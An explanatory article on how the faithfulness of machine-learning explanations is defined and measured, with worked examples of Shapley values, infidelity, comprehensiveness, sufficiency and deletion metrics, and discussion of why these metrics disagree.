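# Measuring whether explanations of machine-learning models are faithful

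## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A deep neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why it labelled one scan as diseased and another as healthy. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed many methods for explaining a model's output after the fact. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it is true of the model, meaning that the features it presents as important are the ones that influenced the output.

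*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", which classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Suppose it labels one post "Atheism" and three people explain the label. The first gives an attribution, which is a list with an importance value for every input feature. "Posting" gets 0.35, "Host" gets 0.15 and the other words get almost nothing (the numbers are invented). The second underlines "Posting" and "Host", which is a rationale, a selection of features without numbers. The third writes a sentence, "The author argues that there is no evidence for God."

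Most readers would prefer the sentence, but it is probably false of this classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. Consistent with this, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, which carry no newsgroup headers.

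All three explanations account for the same number, the model score. This is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw value from which a network calculates the probability. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, hold the class fixed when they evaluate the score on other inputs. If deleting "Posting" changes the prediction from "Atheism" to "Christianity", the score is still the one for "Atheism".

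An explainer is a method that produces explanations. Many explainers, and many tests of explainers, have to remove a feature and put a replacement value, called the baseline, in its place. A word can be deleted from a post, but every pixel in an image must have a value, so Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out patches of the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines: zeros, the average over the data, a random training example, or a blurred copy of the image.

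### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

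Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, can mislead in the same way. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built an image classifier and permanently set to zero the connections that carry information from the bottom of the picture, so that nothing in the lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) could affect the output. The classifier still ranked the right label first for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those connections intact. The researchers then made pictures of two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part of the image and the other below it, in the strip the classifier could not use.

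Grad-CAM, one of the most popular explainers for such networks, also highlighted the lower animal. This was wrong, though a viewer would find nothing odd in a map that highlights both animals. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the strength of each map inside the strip by its total strength, measuring both as vector norms. The ratio should have been zero, but it averaged about 22% for Grad-CAM, and the averages for six related methods ranged from 18% to 56%.

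An image network first produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates one weight per grid, from the grid's average effect on the class score, and adds up the weighted grids. The error arises because each weight covers a whole grid, so Grad-CAM highlights a place where the pattern occurs even if the later layers don't use it. HiResCAM, a variant that uses a separate weight for each location, scored zero in the strip. However, its maps were blank over 61% of the image, a much larger area than the blocked part. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a faithful map to mark all regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Grad-CAM fails this requirement because it also marks regions without that influence, and HiResCAM may fail it by leaving out regions that do have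 it.

Looking at saliency maps is a poor way to catch unfaithful explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the maps from one explainer, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. Grad-CAM passed these checks because its maps respond to the model's weights, but it can still point to places that play no part in the output.

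Training a model to produce better-looking explanations does not guarantee that those explanations are faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) taught networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs, and planted shortcuts such as a coloured square that usually appeared with a certain class. During training, they penalised some of the networks when the heatmaps highlighted areas outside the clothing. This raised the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Showing the networks the clothing without its surroundings during training raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average.

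An unconvincing explanation can be what a user needs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with machine-learning training, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

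A developer debugging a model needs a faithful explanation, because a false one would lead them to look for the wrong fault. Shanklin and colleagues mention two more uses that require faithfulness: a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a US lender that must by law give the main reasons for refusing credit. In each case, someone treats the explanation as evidence about the model.

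An explanation can help people do a task better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never showed how the model reached its answers.

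### Fidelity and other words for the same thing

Researchers have no standard vocabulary for faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls it "correctness", and Jacovi and Goldberg list "accountability", "descriptive accuracy" and "transparency" among the terms others have used for roughly the same idea. "Fidelity" is the most confusing term because it has at least three meanings.

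Many papers use it as a plain synonym of faithfulness, as Dembinsky and colleagues do in their study of shortcuts.

It can also mean how closely a simple stand-in model reproduces the original. This is the sense in LIME, the explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of a post by deleting random words, records the classifier's score for each copy, and fits a small linear model to those scores. The weights of the linear model become the explanation. The misfit between the classifier f and the stand-in g is

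L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over the altered copies and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original post. LIME looks for a stand-in with a small misfit that is also simple enough to read, for example one that uses no more than ten words. Because the fit only has to hold near one post, Ribeiro and colleagues call it local fidelity.

A stand-in model can closely match a classifier's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose that "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, and that the classifier uses only "Posting". A stand-in that uses only "Host" would agree with the classifier on every real post. LIME can expose the mistake because some of its altered copies contain one word without the other, but comparing the models on unaltered posts cannot. Inferring faithfulness from agreement requires assuming that models with the same predictions reason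 in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but do not defend it.

The third use of "fidelity" is as the name of a metric or criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists "Fidelity" among the criteria in a survey of graph neural networks, which take networks of linked nodes as input. Another metric is called "infidelity", and lower values of it are better. A single text can use "fidelity" in more than one of these senses. The section on fidelity in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) covers both LIME's misfit and a group of metrics that alter the input. The least confusing practice is to reserve "fidelity" for the agreement of a stand-in with its original and for metrics with the word in their name, and to use "faithfulness" for the truth of an explanation.

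Researchers who study text generation use "faithfulness" in a different sense, calling a summary faithful if its source document supports what it contains. A reader can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the model that wrote the summary. A summary may be faithful to its source even if the model's account of why it picked those points is untrue.

### Why the correct explanation is usually unknown

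An explanation of a trained network normally cannot be scored by comparing it with the correct one, because no correct one is available. The network's owner can inspect every weight and recompute every output, but the weights do not come with a description in terms of words, objects or symptoms, which is what the explanation is meant to supply.

If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph and leaves out the animal, the heatmap may be right that the model used the background, or the model may have used the animal and the explainer failed. *Unifying VXAI* points out that a person looking at the map cannot tell which happened. A map centred on the animal is also inconclusive, since a faulty explainer can produce one for a model that relies on the background.

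Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Human labels of the "right" features have the same weakness. In its online catalogue of metrics, DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, separates tests of plausibility from tests of faithfulness by the source of the reference answer. If people marked the important features, comparing an explanation with their marks tests plausibility. If the way the data were generated fixes a single valid reason for each label, the comparison can test faithfulness, provided that the model learned that reason. The blocked image network above is one of a small number of cases where researchers know part of the answer because they built it in.

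In all other cases, a metric has to test an explanation indirectly, by checking a prediction that should hold if the explanation is true. For example, if the header words "Posting" and "Host" produced the label "Atheism", deleting them should lower the score for that label, but if the author's argument produced it, deleting them should change the score little.

An explanation rarely states its claim in full. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that these features are enough to support it. For the same model, a rationale can hold on one reading and fail on the other. Suppose the rationale is "Posting" and "Host", but the post also contains "Re", and any one of the three header words is enough for a high score. Keeping only "Posting" and "Host" leaves the score high, so they are enough to support the prediction.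 Deleting them also leaves the score high, because "Re" remains, so the prediction does not depend on them.

Passing a test is limited evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a false explanation can predict the same result as the true one. Failing a test is more informative, but the test itself may be flawed, for instance because it uses an odd baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions across tasks or models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so it will always diverge from the model on some inputs. They prefer to assess how faithful an explainer is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful.

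### The Shapley value

An attribution is even more ambiguous than a rationale, because the number 0.35 could mean several things. One widely used definition, the Shapley value, removes much of the ambiguity. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a model, a feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all orders in which the features can be added to the baseline.

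Take the post about atheism and consider just two features, with everything else held fixed. Let v stand for the model score when only the listed words are present:

- v(neither) = 0.40
- v("Posting") = 0.80
- v("Host") = 0.60
- v(both) = 0.90

Two words can arrive in two orders.

| Order | Effect of "Posting" | Effect of "Host" |
|---|---|---|
| "Posting", then "Host" | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
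| "Host", then "Posting" | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither. Shapley values always add up to this difference. Deleting "Posting" from the full post lowers the score by 0.30, and adding it to the bare post raises the score by 0.40, so neither change equals its Shapley value of 0.35. The two changes differ because the words' effects overlap. Adding both words to the bare post raises the score by 0.50, but the effects of adding each one alone total 0.60. Each word's Shapley value is its effect when added alone minus half of the 0.10 difference.

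The arithmetic is the same with more features, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Ten words require 1,024 values of v and twenty require more than a million, so explainers that use Shapley values usually estimate them for large inputs.

The definition leaves open what it means for a word to be absent. The calculation above deletes absent words. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, which averages the model's score over real inputs that contain the words known to be present. If "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, the averages for either word and for both cover the same posts, so v("Posting"), v("Host") and v(both) are equal. Both words then get the same credit, even if the classifier ignores "Host". The two methods are certain to agree only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a message header are not. Anyone comparing two sets of Shapley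 values for the same prediction therefore needs to know how missing features were handled in each before concluding that one is wrong.

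## Calculating the standard scores

Most of the standard scores are perturbation metrics. The evaluator alters the input, records the change in the model's score, and compares it with what the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues sorted eight of these metrics by the claim each one tests, and their paper includes an example small enough to work through by hand.

The example model has four features. Each is 1 in the input being explained and 0 in the baseline, so removing a feature means changing it from 1 to 0.

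| Features present | Model score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

None of the calculations below requires the two missing pairs. The three candidate attributions for the score of 20 are A = (12, 3, 2, 1), B = (2, 4, 3, 1) and C = (2, 1, 4, 3).

### Predicting how far the model score falls

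If the numbers in an attribution are meant as quantities, they should predict how far the model score falls when features change. Infidelity measures the error of that prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity = E[ (I · φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

where x is the input, s the model score and φ the list of attributions. I is a perturbation, meaning a list of amounts to subtract from the features, and E is the average over many random perturbations. The product I · φ multiplies each amount by the feature's attribution and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall. The term in square brackets is the fall that the evaluator observes after running the model on the changed input. Zero is a perfect result, and there is no upper limit.

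Suppose each perturbation removes one of the four features, with equal probability. The model score then falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Attribution A consists of exactly these numbers, so its infidelity is 0. B is wrong by 10 for feature 1, by 1 for features 2 and 3, and by 0 for feature 4, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. The same calculation gives 28 for C.

Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's score, so a value means little outside the experiment that produced it. For one gradient-based explainer, Yeh and colleagues measured 2.38 on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 15.99 on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and 0.25 on larger ones (ImageNet). The lower value on ImageNet doesn't mean the explainer was most faithful there, because the models and the sizes of their score changes also differed.

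The formula also requires an attribution per unit of each feature, such as a gradient, but many explainers report a feature's whole contribution. If a feature has the value 10 and a baseline of 0, and it contributes 5 to the model score, the correct attribution to enter is 0.5. Entering 5 would predict that removing the feature lowers the score by 50 instead of 5. With whole contributions, the evaluator should remove features completely and add up the contributions of those removed. Both versions give the same result in the four-feature example because every feature changes by 1.

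The evaluator also chooses how to draw the perturbations, and this choice can determine in advance which explainer scores best. Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution has the lowest possible infidelity for several choices. If each perturbation removes one whole feature, the best attribution comes from occlusion, an explainer that removes each feature in turn and reports the fall in the model's output. Attribution A is what occlusion would produce for the example, so its infidelity was bound to be 0. If each perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If the perturbations remove random sets of features with a particular weighting by size, Shapley values do. When the researchers instead removed square patches from the MNIST digits, SHAP, a popular explainer based on Shapley values, had an infidelity of 1.20, compared with 0.46 for an explainer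 they had designed to minimise the error on square patches.

Infidelity is closely related to the agreement between a model and a local stand-in, such as the linear model that LIME fits around one input. Any attribution defines a stand-in g: start from the model score for the full input and subtract the attributions of the missing features. With feature 1 missing, the stand-in for A gives 20 − 12 = 8, which is correct. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this stand-in and the model. A version without units is

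R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · [s(z) − g(z)]² / Σ π(z) · [s(z) − m]²

where z runs over altered copies of the input, π(z) is the weight of each copy and m is the weighted average of the model's scores for them. R² is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a stand-in that does no better than always giving the average. It is negative for one that does worse.

On the four inputs with one feature missing, A has an R² of 1. If the evaluator adds the four listed inputs with two features missing, at equal weight, R² drops to −0.09. With features 3 and 4 missing, for example, the stand-in gives 17 and the model gives 1. Readers therefore can't interpret a figure for local agreement without a description of the altered copies and their weights.

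Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask for less. Their faithfulness correlation requires only that features with larger attributions cause larger falls:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, s(x) − s(x without S) )

The evaluator chooses a number n, draws random sets of n features, and replaces the features in each set with baseline values. The score is Pearson's correlation, across the sets, between the summed attributions and the observed falls in the model's output. It lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) calls this correlation sensitivity-n.

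With sets of one feature, the correlation is 1 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.36 for C. Halving every number in A would leave its correlation at 1 but raise its infidelity from 0 to 9.9. Someone who only needs to know which features matter more can ignore this change, but it would mislead someone who reads "12" as twelve points of model score.

Changing the size of the sets can reverse the result. Across the four pairs of features removed in the table, the correlation for A is −0.82, because removing features 3 and 4, which have the smallest total attribution, causes the largest fall. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds uncertainty. An input with 30 features has 142,506 possible sets of five, and an evaluator will try only a fraction of them. The correlation is undefined for an attribution that gives every feature the same value, because the sums never vary.

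### Removing the features that the explanation names

A rationale has no numbers to compare with the observed falls. If the prediction depends on the selected features, however, removing them should lower the model score. In *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label, DeYoung and colleagues introduced a metric for this called comprehensiveness:

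comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

R is the rationale, and s is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the original text. Higher scores are better. Because s is a probability, the score lies between −1 and 1, and a negative score means that removing the rationale raised s.

To apply the metric to an attribution, the evaluator first selects the k features with the highest values as the rationale. With k = 2, A selects features 1 and 2. Removing them leaves features 3 and 4, for which the model score is 6, so the comprehensiveness of A is 20 − 6 = 14. B selects features 2 and 3 and gets 15. C selects features 3 and 4 and gets 19, so it ranks first despite having the worst infidelity. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the model score by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The infidelity calculation did not measure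 this joint effect because it removed one feature at a time.

Once the top features are known, comprehensiveness doesn't use the sizes of the attributions, so it can be applied to explainers whose numbers were never meant to predict score changes. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) generate two sets of altered inputs, those that flip the classifier's decision and those that do not, and rate each feature from 0 to 1 by how differently its values are distributed in the two sets. They call their explanations "more faithful" because these did better than those of other explainers on comprehensiveness and sufficiency (the matching metric for keeping features) on two medical datasets. Such results support the choice and order of the top features, but they cannot show that a rating of 0.8 means twice as much influence as one of 0.4.

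The choice of k is arbitrary, so several metrics average over many values. DeYoung and colleagues do this with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2017 for heatmaps, is the average fall over the first L removals:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k)], for k = 0, 1, …, L

In the main experiments, each image was divided into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, and the squares were replaced with random pixel values, starting with the most important. A higher value of the metric is better, since a good ranking of the squares should make the model's score fall early.

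The deletion metric, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same idea but measures the area under the curve of the remaining model score, so lower is better. For attribution A, the evaluator removes features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4:

| Removed so far | Share of features removed | Remaining model score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
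| All | 1 | 0 |

The area between two neighbouring points is the width of the step times the average of the two scores. The first step contributes 0.25 × (20 + 8)/2 = 3.5, the second 0.25 × (8 + 6)/2 = 1.75, the third 0.25 × (6 + 0)/2 = 0.75 and the last 0, so the deletion area is 6. The AOPC is the average fall from the starting score in the same table, which is (0 + 12 + 14 + 20 + 20)/5 = 13.2.

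The deletion area is 8 for B and 7.25 for C, so A ranks first again. C does better than A once two features have been removed, but removing its first feature lowers the model score by only 2 points, compared with 12 for A.

Software may give the same procedure another name and require a particular kind of input. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses the Selectivity metric from Quantus, a library of explanation metrics. Selectivity also removes features in order of importance, and the paper reports it on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Because Quantus implements Selectivity for images, the researchers had to reshape every table row so that each feature took the place of a pixel.

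The prediction gap on important features (PGI), from the OpenXAI benchmark, disturbs features without removing them. For a given k it is

PGI = E[ |s(x) − s(x′)| ]

where x′ is a copy of the input with random noise added to the top k features. Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced it, report the area under this quantity as k varies. For probabilities, each value lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The vertical bars discard the direction of the change. If disturbing the top features raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, PGI counts 0.3 in the explanation's favour, whereas comprehensiveness would count a rise of that size as −0.3. PGI also depends on the amount of noise, since a disturbance too small to move the model score gives every explanation a value near zero.

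### Keeping only the features that the explanation names

A different reading of a rationale is that the selected features are enough to support the prediction. The corresponding metric from *ERASER* is sufficiency:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

A lower sufficiency score is better, although the name suggests the opposite. For probabilities, the score again ranges from −1 to 1, and it is negative if the selected features alone get a higher model score than the full input. Keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a model score of 1, so A has a sufficiency of 20 − 1 = 19. B gets 20 − 7 = 13 and C gets 20 − 6 = 14, so B has the best score.

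Comparing rationales by sufficiency or comprehensiveness is fair only if they are the same length. A rationale that listed all four features would have a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 20, the best possible scores here, but it would not show which features mattered most.

Insertion is the counterpart of deletion. The evaluator starts from a baseline, restores features from most to least important, and measures the area under the curve, where a higher area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. For B, the order is 2, 3, 1, 4 and the model scores are 0, 0, 7, 19 and 20, which gives an area of 9.

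The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the formula for PGI but adds the noise to all features outside the top k. A lower PGU is better, because features ranked as unimportant should not affect the model score. PGU is usually a milder test than sufficiency because slight noise leaves most of the information in those features intact. A rationale can therefore do well on PGU even if its own features would not be enough to produce the prediction.

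The results for the example follow. The ranges apply when the model score is a probability. Shanklin and colleagues point out that dividing the model scores and attributions by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking.

| Metric | Better | Range | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature at a time | Lower | 0 upwards | 0 | 25.5 | 28 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | Higher | −1 to 1 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.36 |
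| Comprehensiveness, top two | Higher | −1 to 1 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0 to 1 | 6 | 8 | 7.25 |
| Sufficiency, top two | Lower | −1 to 1 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0 to 1 | 7.5 | 9 | 8.25 |

A ranks first on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because the metrics test different claims about the model. Every number in the table is exact, so the differences don't come from sampling error or bad measurement.

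### Checking that the attributions add up

Some evaluations include a simpler check, which compares the sum of the attributions with the difference in model score between the input and the baseline. An explainer is complete if the two are always equal:

Σ φᵢ = s(x) − s(baseline)

None of the three attributions passes. The difference is 20, but A adds up to 18 and B and C to 10 each. A fails even though it exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone. Doubling every number in B would make it pass without changing the relative importance it assigns to the features. The attribution (5, 5, 5, 5) also passes, although removing feature 1 alone matters far more than removing feature 4 alone.

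Some explainers pass for every model because of how they calculate attributions. Shapley values pass because the successive effects of adding the features in any one order add up to the total change, and averaging over orders preserves that total. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input along a straight line in small steps. At each step, it multiplies each feature's gradient by the distance the feature moves in that step, and then it adds up all the products. With small enough steps, the sum is again the total change in the model score.

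Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as a theorem about the method, which holds for any model or dataset. Checking completeness can still catch a programming mistake, or an approximation that uses too few steps. But the check is worthless for comparing explainers, because it favours those with the guarantee built in over those without it, such as the plain gradient, regardless of which describes the model better.

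### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness does not protect against a common mistake in reading attributions, though it might seem to show that an explainer has accounted for everything. People often take a positive attribution to mean that a higher value of the feature would raise the model score, and an attribution of zero to mean that the feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that neither inference is valid in general for complete explainers.

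A lending model with one feature, income, is enough to show why. Suppose that income runs from 0 to 10, the applicant is at 5, the baseline is 0, and the model score s is linear between the values below (the numbers are invented). Because income is the only feature, every complete explainer must give it the attribution s(5) − s(0).

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
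| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Models 1 and 2 give income the same attribution, even though a higher income doesn't help the applicant under Model 1 and helps a great deal under Model 2. Models 2 and 3 match at every income between 4 and 6 but still produce different attributions. The attribution depends on the model score at the baseline, which may be unrelated to how the model behaves near the applicant.

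Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features by assuming that the explainer is also linear. By their definition, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear explainer gives each feature the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The researchers show that, for any complete and linear explainer, some model has any given attribution together with any given behaviour near the input.

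They then consider a user who looks only at the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has, for instance whether the model score rises or falls with income. The user's rule has a sensitivity, the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and a specificity, the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Both are worst-case figures over all the models under consideration. The theorem is that

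sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and most explainers give the right answer for them.

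A guarantee over all possible models is a lot to ask, and networks trained on real data may be better behaved. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction to see how the model responded, then tried to infer the response from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, a smoothed version of it and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no explainer did on images. The image results are weaker evidence because the researchers tested individual pixels, while their SHAP estimates came from blocking out groups of pixels.

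Shapley values still correctly report an average over the orders in which features can be added, and they may do well on a metric that removes features to the same baseline. But the theorem rules out using them as evidence about small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded, from Shapley values close to zero, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That conclusion needs to be tested by changing the criteria and recalculating the ratio.

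The researchers recommend querying the model directly for questions about its behaviour near the input. The gradient is reliable if the neighbourhood is small enough. For larger ones, the user can run the model on randomly altered copies of the input, provided that the model's output cannot change arbitrarily fast. Suppose the output changes by no more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives five runs a probability of over 90% of detecting such an effect, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

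*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a further limit on ranking features across retrained models. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. Ranking the features correctly for each model then produces an order that changes between training runs, while any fixed order is wrong for some of the models. Leaving the two features unordered is the only way to avoid both problems. A good faithfulness score for one model's ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ranking holds for a retrained copy, even an equally accurate one.

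## Choosing a metric for a given use and reporting the choice

In the four-feature example, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first, so a developer who reports only one of them has decided, perhaps without noticing, which kind of explanation will rank highest. Shanklin and colleagues break that decision into parts and ask what could justify each one.

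### Three choices inside every metric

Three choices define a perturbation metric: which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original input x, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. In symbols,

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(s(x), s(x′)) ]

where s is the model score, ℓ is the rule that rates the response to each altered input, and A is the operation that combines the ratings, usually an average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six are enough to show the pattern.

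| Metric | Altered inputs | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | A fall close to the predicted one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | Larger falls for sets with larger total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | A fall | One comparison |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top features replaced | A fall | Average |
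| PGI | Noise added to top features | A change in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A score that stays high | One comparison |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC give high scores for the same model response and differ only in the altered inputs they use. PGI differs from both in its altered inputs and in the response it scores highly. The form covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it excludes tests that retrain the model after removing features.

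### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but does not determine what the claim is. An attribution could predict score changes, rank features, or pick out the top few. They think the explanation's use has to determine which of these claims it makes. They compare this view with two other accounts of why metrics disagree.

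One possibility is that the metrics measure rival concepts, as happens with fairness, where two people can agree on every fact about a decision and still dispute whether it was fair. The same would be true of faithfulness if one researcher accepted only explanations that match the model's internal computation, while another asked only whether removing the named features lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share a standard, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their general form for a metric admits only those that use these scores, so a concept that depends on the model's internals could not have appeared among the eight. They therefore show that these perturbation metrics share a concept, but not that the whole field does.

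The other account treats the metrics as noisy measures of one quantity, so averaging them would bring the evaluator closer to the truth. The four-feature example counts against this, because its scores are exact and still disagree. Some disagreement is noise, however. Two lenders who both compare an applicant with the average approved applicant may estimate that average from different samples. More data would bring their results together, but it would not reconcile a lender who uses approved applicants with one who uses all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of baseline can be a matter of measurement or of meaning, depending on the setting.

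### When perfect faithfulness is useless

Research on graph neural networks had already led to a similar view. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of these networks, rejected using a single faithfulness measure for all datasets and types of explanation. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) that, for some networks and inputs, changing only which alterations are permitted can move a score across the metric's whole range.

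Their experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. They scored the explanations from three graph classifiers for sufficiency, on a scale where 100 is best. One classifier scored higher than another, 81 to 78, when the alterations could swap in parts of other graphs, but lower, 82 to 84, when the alterations only deleted links. Neither gap is larger than the spread across five training runs.

Azzolin and colleagues also question whether faithfulness is always a sensible goal. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. In a graph network, each layer passes information one link further, so a network with three layers classifies a node using everything within three links. If the network is also injective, meaning it never gives different inputs the same internal summary, every node in that neighbourhood affects the output.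 The only strictly faithful explanation is then the whole neighbourhood, or the whole graph if the network is classifying graphs rather than nodes. Such an explanation is useless because it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

The proof does not cover modular graph networks, in which one part selects a piece of the graph and another classifies using only that piece. Strictly faithful explanations can be informative for these networks, but popular designs let information from the rest of the graph leak into the classification. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks designed to explain themselves can produce explanations unrelated to how they infer labels.

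For ordinary graph networks, Azzolin and colleagues suggest looking for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole neighbourhood. Someone then has to decide how much change in the output to tolerate, which is another choice the word "faithful" does not settle. A credit model that used each of its forty fields a little would raise the same problem, which US law avoids by requiring only the principal reasons.

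### What a lender has to tell a rejected applicant

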